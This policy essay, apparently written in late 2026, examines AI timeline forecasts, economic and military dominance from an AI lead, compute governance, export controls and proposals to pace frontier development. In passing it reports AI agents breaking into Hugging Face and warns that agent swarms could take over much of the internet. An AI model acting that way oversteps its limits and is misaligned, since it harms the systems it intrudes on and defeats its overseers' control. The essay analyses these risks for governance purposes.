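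Several of these methods reach a date in 2027 just by extending the recent pace in a straight line, without assuming that research will speed up further. The forecast therefore depends heavily on where the group sets the threshold for a superhuman researcher, which nobody has observed. The dates also rest on much of the same evidence, above all METR's report and Anthropic's internal figures, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The group published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

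The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measured progress was about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported in August that their dates had hardly changed. By November they judged the speed-up from AI to be five months ahead of the scenario. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a forecast that one partly redacted report can move this far could move back after the next one.

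### A slower panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. In April and May 2026, it asked them when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Most of the panel also had to agree that such a system existed.

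According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median superforecaster said 2047.

Different definitions explain part of the gap with the AI Futures Project. A company could have superhuman AI researchers in its own data centre long before a product existed that beat accountants, lawyers and teachers at an acceptable price. But definitions cannot explain a gap of two decades if AI researchers quickly improve everything else, as the AI Futures Project expects. The median panellist must doubt that research can be automated soon or that automating it would improve everything else so quickly.

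The panel gave its answers half a year before METR's report, and within weeks a new model came close to one of the panel's year-end forecasts. The median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey had closed. If that forecast proves too low, the panel's long-range dates might be too late, but a benchmark of software tasks is weak evidence about office jobs in general.

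### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought, a research organisation, examined whether a lead in AI could become economic dominance without a war. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from an economy in which AI and robots do all the work. Output can then buy more workers, which produce more output, so growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. The basic equation is

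Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k sets how strong the feedback is. Under this equation, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size. The table follows two economies that start at 60 and 40 and do not trade or copy each other. It measures time as a share of the period after which the equation gives the larger one infinite output.

| Time elapsed | Larger economy has grown | Smaller economy has grown | Ratio |
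|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | | | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 2 |
| 90% | 10-fold | 2.5-fold | 6 |
| 99% | 100-fold | 2.9-fold | 51 |

No real economy can reach infinite output, and the equation leaves out shortages of chips, electricity and good ideas. If both economies grew at the same steady percentage, the ratio would stay at 1.5, and if diminishing returns slowed growth as an economy got larger, the ratio would shrink. Forethought accepts that growth will eventually stop at the limits of technology and that others would then catch up, unless the leader had used its lead to seize a lasting resource such as solar energy in space. It also notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

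If other countries trade with one another, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow them, because otherwise they would together form the larger economy. The United States produces about a quarter. Forethought thinks AI could bring it past half, because Britain's share rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution and a similar gain relative to the rest of the world would lift the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

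No country can make advanced chips alone, and Forethought uses this to estimate how much output a country would lose by ending trade. Even if a sudden end to trade cut everyone's output to a third, a country that had produced more than half of the total would still produce more than half. That assumes both sides would be hurt equally, which is doubtful when one of them needs ASML's machines and Taiwan's factories.

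*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models a leader and a follower that differ in technology, in how widely they deploy it and in how much hardware they own. The model includes a limit on hardware, and Sytsma runs thousands of simulations with different assumptions. In some, copying and the slow pace of investment close the gap. In others, a modest lead grows into extreme dominance, either through AI that improves itself or because the leader earns more from deployment and spends the money on hardware. The simulations show which mechanisms could produce dominance, but not how likely they are. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that it works reliably.

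### Research limited by compute

AI researchers need computers for their experiments, so doubling the number of researchers does not double the number of experiments. How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace testing. Suppose research work and experiment compute count equally and the compute is fixed. If more thought can partly make up for fewer experiments, as in Cotra's calculation, a hundredfold increase in work makes algorithms improve ten times as fast. If the two are much harder to substitute for each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), the same increase makes algorithms improve slightly less than twice as fast, and no amount of extra work can double the speed.

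Cotra's estimate that algorithms are already improving two to three times as fast suggests that this ceiling is too low. A ceiling of four or five would fit the evidence and would still stop the acceleration fairly soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

A shortage of compute would also do little to help China. A Chinese laboratory with a copy of the best American model and a tenth of the leader's compute could run only a tenth as many AI researchers and experiments. The shortage would slow both sides, but it would slow the follower more. It would help the follower only if the leader ran into diminishing returns first.

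### Leaks and copying

Forethought considers the most serious objection to its own argument to be that rivals can copy the leader. Rivals matched OpenAI's o1 within months, and any company that sells access to a model risks distillation, in which others train their own models on its outputs. The leader could keep its best models to itself, but it would give up revenue and might lose customers to Chinese companies. Much of the gain from AI would also depend on factories and workers abroad. Forethought expects American AI to direct German workers in German factories, which would leave the new machines in Germany. It concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

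A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that AI researchers would make secrets easier to keep. A company staffed by AI has no employees for a foreign government to bribe or a rival to hire, and a leader with much better AI should also be harder to hack. This is plausible for a late stage of automation. In the near term, people still run the laboratories, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher developed soon, and perhaps the model itself.

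Stealing the leader's weights would close the gap in models immediately, but the thief would have to run them on its own chips and would start to fall behind again if it had fewer than the leader. Copying a published method takes longer. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory needs perhaps three months to train a model with a method it already understands. A three-month delay would leave it behind the leader by a factor of 1.7 if capability doubles every four months, and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every month.

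### Sabotage and attack

A government that expects a rival's lead to become permanent has a strong reason to act before that happens. Large AI data centres are easy to find, as satellite measurements of Horinger and Colossus 2 show, and they depend on power lines and cooling equipment that are hard to protect. In the *Intelligence Rising* games, the losing bloc often used force to keep the winner from deploying its AI. In Sytsma's simulations, the follower also has reason to act early, since it gains far more from intervening while the gap is small, and intervention rarely works once self-improving AI drives the lead.

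In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use this to argue against racing. If superintelligent AI would give its owner decisive military power, a race to build it makes war between great powers more likely, because the losing side may prefer to fight early. Anyone who expects a decisive advantage therefore cannot assume that the other side will wait.

A leader might protect itself by keeping its progress secret, spreading its compute over many sites or using better AI to defend its networks. But rivals who cannot see how far ahead the leader is may assume the worst. According to the LessWrong comment, a country with a head start would outgrow the others only if they neither attack it nor impose a very strong trade embargo.

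### From better models to decisive military advantage

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*, predicted that superintelligence would give a "decisive military advantage", perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. But that comparison also suggests limits, since America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years and did not prevent the Berlin blockade. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise doubt that the winner of an AI race could completely dominate the losers.

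The usual reply is that superintelligent AI, unlike a bomb, could invent new weapons. Those weapons would still have to be built, however, and armed forces have often taken years to field new weapons and learn to use them. Forethought's work on whether a single company could outgrow the world gives an idea of how fast industry might expand. A company that starts with $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months before rivals catch up would have to double its machinery every month to pass the world's roughly $400 trillion. Forethought estimated that machinery would double about once a year just after AGI, which would give the company about $1.7 trillion after nine months. It has since said that faster doubling is more plausible if software improves explosively first.

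Cyberattacks could come sooner because they need no factories. A leader might damage a rival's networks, power supply or data centres within weeks of building a much better model. The attack would give it decisive power only if the rival could not retaliate, and a nuclear-armed rival could. If the rival launched 500 warheads and the leader's defences stopped 99% of them, five would still get through. The leader would have to disable nearly all the warheads before launch, including those on submarines at sea, and trust that an untested system had worked.

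## Where safety measures can take hold

A lead can bring leverage as well as wealth or military strength. Leverage here means the ability to make others meet a safety condition, such as testing a model before release or letting inspectors watch a training run. A supplier has leverage when it controls something others need, but they will accept its conditions only if going without would be worse. A government also has leverage over companies on its territory because it can pass laws.

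Four tests help to identify where in the chain suppliers have the leverage to set safety conditions. There should be few suppliers, or buyers will go to one that sets no conditions. The activity should be visible, so that somebody can check whether others are complying. The supplier should be able to withhold access, and its lead should last long enough for the conditions to have an effect.

| Stage | Few suppliers? | Visible activity? | Can suppliers withhold access? | Lasting lead? |
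|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, above all ASML, TSMC and Nvidia | Large data centres yes, small ones no | Before a sale, or at any time if the chips are rented | Years in lithography |
| Models | A handful at the frontier, more just behind it | Only to insiders and inspectors | Closed models yes, open-weight models no | Months |
| Deployment | A few cloud companies, countless applications | Partly | Hosted services yes, downloaded models no | Depends on adoption |
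| Military use | Few for large systems, many for small drones | Rarely | Seldom after delivery | Depends on the weapon |

### The case for governing compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for using chips to govern AI. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, and many people can use the same copy at once. Chips are physical objects, so suppliers can refuse to sell them, and regulators can count them and measure what they do. A large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Only a few companies can design and make the best chips.

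These properties closely match three of the four tests. Sastry and his co-authors did not include the fourth, a lasting lead, and much of what has weakened their case since 2024 concerns how long a lead in chips matters.

They described three ways to use chips to govern AI. Governments could see more of what developers are doing, for example by requiring cloud companies to report large training runs or by keeping an international register of chips. They could steer compute towards safer uses or change the overall pace of progress. They could also enforce rules, for example by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run, or by limiting how many chips can connect to one another, which would stop a buyer from combining small purchases into a supercomputer.

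Sastry and colleagues disagreed about which of these ideas, if any, governments should adopt. They warned that monitoring could expose personal data and trade secrets and that control over compute could concentrate power, so they recommended leaving small-scale computing alone. They also admitted that their focus on deep learning, which uses far more compute than some other AI methods, inclined them to see compute as important.

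### What has happened to the case since 2024

Several rules use the amount of compute in a training run as a sign of how dangerous a model might be. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An American executive order of 2023 set a reporting threshold ten times higher, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Efficient training can keep a model below both thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took only about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

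Better algorithms move more models below compute thresholds every year. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge dissertation, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability in language models halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. At that rate, an ability that first needs 10²⁶ operations needs only 10²⁵ after about 28 months, or after 18 to 43 months at the ends of the interval. A fixed threshold therefore keeps a dangerous ability within regulators' view for two or three years, and distillation can shorten that period. Regulators can lower the threshold, but they then have to watch many more developers.

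Kembery argues that governments wrote their rules for large, closed models in big data centres, while AI may move towards small, hidden, decentralised and open-weight ones. He wants more focus on information security and access to algorithms, and accepts that measures in these areas have ethical drawbacks. His warning about small models was partly premature, since the best models of 2026 still come from the companies with the most compute. Epoch AI's work on MiniMax and Z.ai supports a narrower point, that a tenth of the compute can be enough to stay fairly close to those companies.

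A limit on training runs doesn't cover inference, the running of a model after training. Reasoning models do better when they work on a problem for longer, so someone with a modest model can get better results from it by using more chips. Inference is also harder to restrict because it is easier to split between small sites. But anyone who wants to run a million agents needs a great many chips, wherever the model came from. Chip controls are becoming less useful for limiting who has a capable model, and more useful for limiting how many copies they can run.

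An American register of chips would miss the ones Huawei makes. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's 2026 output will be over a thousand times what a developer needs to train a model the size of R1 in about five months. Huawei's chips have caused problems in training, so not all of that compute is usable. Even so, a scheme to limit dangerous training in China now needs Beijing's cooperation. With that cooperation, the scheme could cover most of the world's AI compute, because the United States and China together hold about 82% of it.

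Such an agreement would also need better inspection than satellites can provide. The high end of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger is almost four times the low end. An inspector with the same images could confirm that the campus exists but could not tell whether its compute was within a limit.

The leverage also depends on whether a supplier rents or sells the chips. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei pointed out that a cloud company can cut off a customer instantly, while a customer who owns enough chips can train one model after another. Chipmaking machines worried him more, since their owner can keep producing chips. On this reasoning, the United States keeps more control by renting chips than by selling them, and the November rule gives up some of that control by making Chinese companies harder to serve. Officials could instead make safety tests a condition of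 the licences that the rule requires. None of the conditions they attached to H200 sales in January 2026 concerned the safety of the models buyers would train.

### A lead as time for safety

A lead in models gives the leader time to work on safety. In the same interview, Amodei said that if the United States and China were neck and neck, neither would have a reason to stop and check what it was building. With a two-year lead, he said, American developers might spend six months making sure their models were safe. He wanted export controls to create that lead, but conceded that the attempt "may be futile".

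Nobody has measured a lead that long. Most recent estimates run from about four to nine months, though some are shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. With a 93-day lead, using a quarter of it, as in Amodei's example, would give developers just over three weeks.

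The leader can also slow down for a while instead of stopping. Suppose it is eight months ahead and halves its pace while the follower keeps going at full speed. The gap closes by half a month every month, so the lead lasts 16 months. In that time the leader makes eight months' worth of progress, which leaves eight extra months for safety work. Stopping completely would also give it eight, since the follower would catch up after eight months. Against an independent follower, the extra time always equals the lead, however the leader spreads it out.

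That changes if the follower relies on the leader's outputs. Suppose the follower slows to three quarters of its old speed when the leader halves its speed. The gap then closes by only a quarter of a month each month, and the lead lasts 32 months, of which 16 are extra time.

If METR is right that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, halving that pace would only return the company to its pace of 2024 and 2025.

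### The 2026 debate on pacing

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that once AI systems automate AI research, progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

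Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the letter and counts 1,224 signatures a day later. The total had reached 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. Fortune reported that Amodei and Meta's chief scientist had signed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

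The signatories accept that no laboratory can realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, answered that the companies "could just stop". Others suspected established companies of trying to keep out newcomers. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes both complaints and notes that nobody has proved the second. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the signatories' wording was far too mild and doubted that security measures could contain AI that improves itself.

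The case for slowing down grew stronger that summer, when OpenAI paused parts of its model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

Amodei made his own proposal in September. In 2023 he saw little point in a pause, because models could not yet act as agents or seriously deceive anyone, and researchers would have learned little from them. Current models show many of the problems that researchers need to study, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet.

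His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its promises. Bank supervisors already work this way.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need government help, partly because agreements between competitors can break antitrust law.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

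The evaluators would provide visibility, which the model stage lacks most. Anthropic committed to them immediately, but the other two steps depend on other people. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind backed the plan within a day, while Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down two days earlier. Karpf asked why the industry should police itself at all, especially under the guidance of the company that was winning.

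By the end of November, Amodei wanted a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that Amodei wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low and that by racing to lead on safety, the company also draws others into racing towards superintelligence.

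The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new model to help build the next one. According to Parekh, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, and Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a new model every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, and a 90-day wait by at most 75%. The effect would be smaller in practice because researchers could keep using the previous model. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which is weak evidence that investors did not expect the delay to cost the company much.

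### How much of China's progress depends on America

Opponents of pacing say that China would catch up. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, posted on LessWrong on 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that today's gap is a poor guide to whether it would. They ask what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and the use of American models in research. They single out distillation because it may matter a great deal and American companies can act against it.

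Their distinction between homegrown and American-derived progress makes it easy to calculate how much extra time an American slowdown provides. If the homegrown part of Chinese progress continues at full speed and the American-derived part slows in step with American progress, the extra time equals the lead divided by the homegrown share. The table assumes an eight-month lead and an American pace cut by half.

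| Homegrown share of Chinese progress | Chinese speed | How long the lead lasts | Extra time for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 16 months | 8 months |
| 75% | 0.88 | 21 months | 11 months |
| 50% | 0.75 | 32 months | 16 months |
| 25% | 0.63 | 64 months | 32 months |

*America First*, a newsletter essay from the summer, argues that if Chinese models mostly follow American ones, Washington could slow AI development worldwide without a treaty. Its author calls this speculation and suggests measuring how much of each foreign model comes from American ones, which nobody knows.

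The simple calculation probably overstates the case for slowing down alone. A follower eight months behind still has eight months of published American progress to copy, so it would not slow immediately. Chinese developers may also come to depend less on American models. On the other hand, American companies could cut off part of the help they provide. If half of Chinese progress is homegrown and the rest stopped, Chinese developers would progress at half speed, and American developers could also slow to half speed without losing any of their lead.

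Parrack reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He defines pacing as running research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute that laboratories spend on it, while continuing to deploy models. He thinks the lasting American advantage is compute rather than a research lead of a few months. He estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and could therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast. It could give up much of that speed without falling behind.

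Parrack also calculates that if China put half its compute into research and an American laboratory matched it, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for deployment. If three American laboratories each matched it separately, the figure would be 15, so the argument holds even if they don't cooperate. But it depends on the nine-to-one American lead in compute, and Parrack lists the failure of export controls among the main objections to his case. China could also pool its compute in one project while American companies kept theirs separate.

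Parrack adds that going slower may be a small sacrifice, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Laboratories could also use the time to improve their security, because if China can steal the best model, the lead disappears overnight and leaves no room to slow down.

### Tests, contracts and time to adapt

Governments can require tests before a company releases a model. Amodei proposed this in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted officials to have the power to stop a release. Parekh's newsletter says Washington had acted quickly that month, taking Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricting OpenAI's. A newsletter is weak evidence for such a major step, but a government can clearly stop a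 company on its own territory from selling a service.

Release tests don't cover a company's internal use of a model, which can go on for months before release and is how AI speeds up its own development. Amodei's speed limit is meant to cover this use. Foreign open-weight models are even harder to control. Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3 for anyone to download in late July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, and nobody can recall them. An American regulator could stop American cloud companies from hosting such a model, but it couldn't stop a hacker from running a copy. Anthropic has called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation and says it has never advocated a ban on open weights, according to Willison.

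Buyers can set conditions too. A hospital can refuse to pay for a diagnostic tool until outsiders have tested it on real patients. Such a test would have exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis predictor before doctors relied on it. Governments buy enough to influence suppliers, and Washington could attach safety requirements to the financing it offers under its AI exports programme. But these conditions bind only suppliers who want the contract, and many users of Alibaba's Qwen models never sign one because Alibaba gives the models away.

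Deployment has few chokepoints because it requires few scarce resources. Millions of people and companies use AI in different ways, mostly in private, and can switch models in an afternoon. The exception is cloud computing, where a few companies, most of them American, serve customers around the world and can close their accounts.

Where nobody can control access, safety depends on defenders adapting before a dangerous ability spreads. The time they have is roughly the lag between the first closed model with the ability and the first open-weight one, so Raschka's figures give a rough estimate of it. Suppose a new model finds flaws in widely used software, and defenders repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 30 days. About 12% are still vulnerable after 93 days and fewer than 2% after 177 days, so the extra 84 days cut the number of vulnerable systems about sevenfold.

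Raschka made his comparison in a week of announcements about cryptography. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies disclosed that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are withholding the methods and plan to finish their own move to newer standards in the first half of 2027. If models with that ability went on sale in January, a three-month lag would mean that anyone could download a model with the same ability in April. That would possibly be before either company had finished its move, and certainly before slower organisations had.

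A model's average lag behind its rivals can be a misleading guide to its lag in a particular skill. Kimi K3 trailed American models by much more in hacking than on general tests, so defenders may have more time to defend against hacking than the averages suggest. They also have to use that time well, and Leicht and Singer (2026) doubt that most institutions, including governments, can keep up with AI at its present speed (*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Carnegie Endowment).

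### Rules for military use

A company that hosts a model has some leverage over armed forces that use it. For example, the Pentagon's Maven system runs on Claude, and Anthropic can set terms in the contract. Nobody has similar leverage over forces that use drones with onboard processors, because the maker cannot easily withdraw the software after delivery and many other workshops can build such drones.

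States have limited weapons in the past when they could count them. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed on ratios for their battleships, which were too large to hide and took years to build. Counting would not be enough for autonomous weapons, because two drones with the same hardware may differ only in whether a person has to choose the target, and a software update can remove that requirement overnight. Inspectors would have to read the code of every version, which no armed force is likely to allow.

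Even so, governments agreed on 21 November 2026, at a UN arms conference in Geneva, to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), in The Science Diplomat, reports that they had discussed the issue for 13 years. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, so the countries with the most to gain from the weapons are among the least willing to accept limits. Two years is also a long time compared with how quickly Ukraine changes its drone software.

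Domestic law could come sooner than an agreement between rivals. Amodei has suggested banning the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, according to Axios. A government can enforce such a ban on its own police and army without a rival's consent, though it would not limit the use of these weapons abroad.

### If leads compound or reset

The best place to apply pressure depends on β, which measures how strongly a lead at one stage carries over to the next. The table shows how many times larger the American lead would become at each later stage if the United States halved China's supply of chips, assuming β is the same for every link and nothing else changes.

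| β | Models | Deployment | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

These numbers also help estimate what a chip supplier could demand. If leads compound, a country cut off from chips falls further behind at each stage, so it should accept quite strict conditions to keep its supply. Governments would then do best to concentrate on chips and act early. They would also have to restrain the leader at that point, since nobody could do so later.

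At a β of 0.6, near the middle of the estimates for the link from chips to models, halving the supply of chips hardly affects military use, so Chinese leaders would concede little on weapons to avoid such a cut. Safety measures would then have to work separately at each stage, through release tests, contracts, software repairs and arms agreements. The short lead would give American developers little time for safety, but a rival would also have less to fear from an agreement, because neither side could turn a small advantage into a decisive one. The table leaves out the chips that countries use directly to run models in business and war, so it understates the influence of compute on the later stages.

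If AI takes over its own development, β could rise quickly, and it would if research sped up only for the leader. A government that waited for proof of this would have lost most of its leverage over the leading company by the time it acted.

### Objections

Restricting chip sales can destroy the leverage they provide. A threat to withhold chips works only while the buyer depends on them, and every restriction gives Chinese developers a reason to buy from Huawei. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues listed evasion and decoupling among the risks, and Moonshot now plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. When ChinaTalk put Nvidia's version of this argument to Amodei in 2025, he agreed that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years. He thought that would be too late to matter because he expected the critical period to be 2026 to 2030. His answer is reasonable if powerful AI arrives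 on his timetable. But if it arrives only in 2050, the median date in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts, then by his estimate China would have caught up in chips 10 to 15 years earlier.

Export controls also antagonize China, whose cooperation a slowdown needs. Amodei's September essay called for global coordination but also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking machines. Beijing called his slowdown plan a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026). In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would respond if America gained the overwhelming lead that Amodei wants, and why anyone should assume that America would still control AI that powerful. Hostility over chips has not ruled out every agreement, though. Amodei notes that the White House took steps that same month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline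 doesn't reduce either side's capabilities, so it shows little about whether they would accept limits that do.

Some critics, such as Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, reject slowing down altogether. Their argument is strongest if Chinese progress is mostly homegrown and the American lead is short, because a slowdown would then use up the whole lead within months. It is weak if Parrack is right that compute matters more.

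The hardest objection for supporters of export controls to answer is that a protected lead may encourage the leader to go faster. A lead over China improves safety only if American companies use it for safety, and they are also competing with each other. Amodei admits that leading the field speeds it up, and models of staged races suggest that the more valuable a lead in chips will be later, the harder companies compete for it now. Mowshowitz doubts that companies will often be willing to use up their whole lead on safety. Export controls also give Washington no power over these companies. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an American company, and only American law or the company itself could have set the conditions that might have stopped them.
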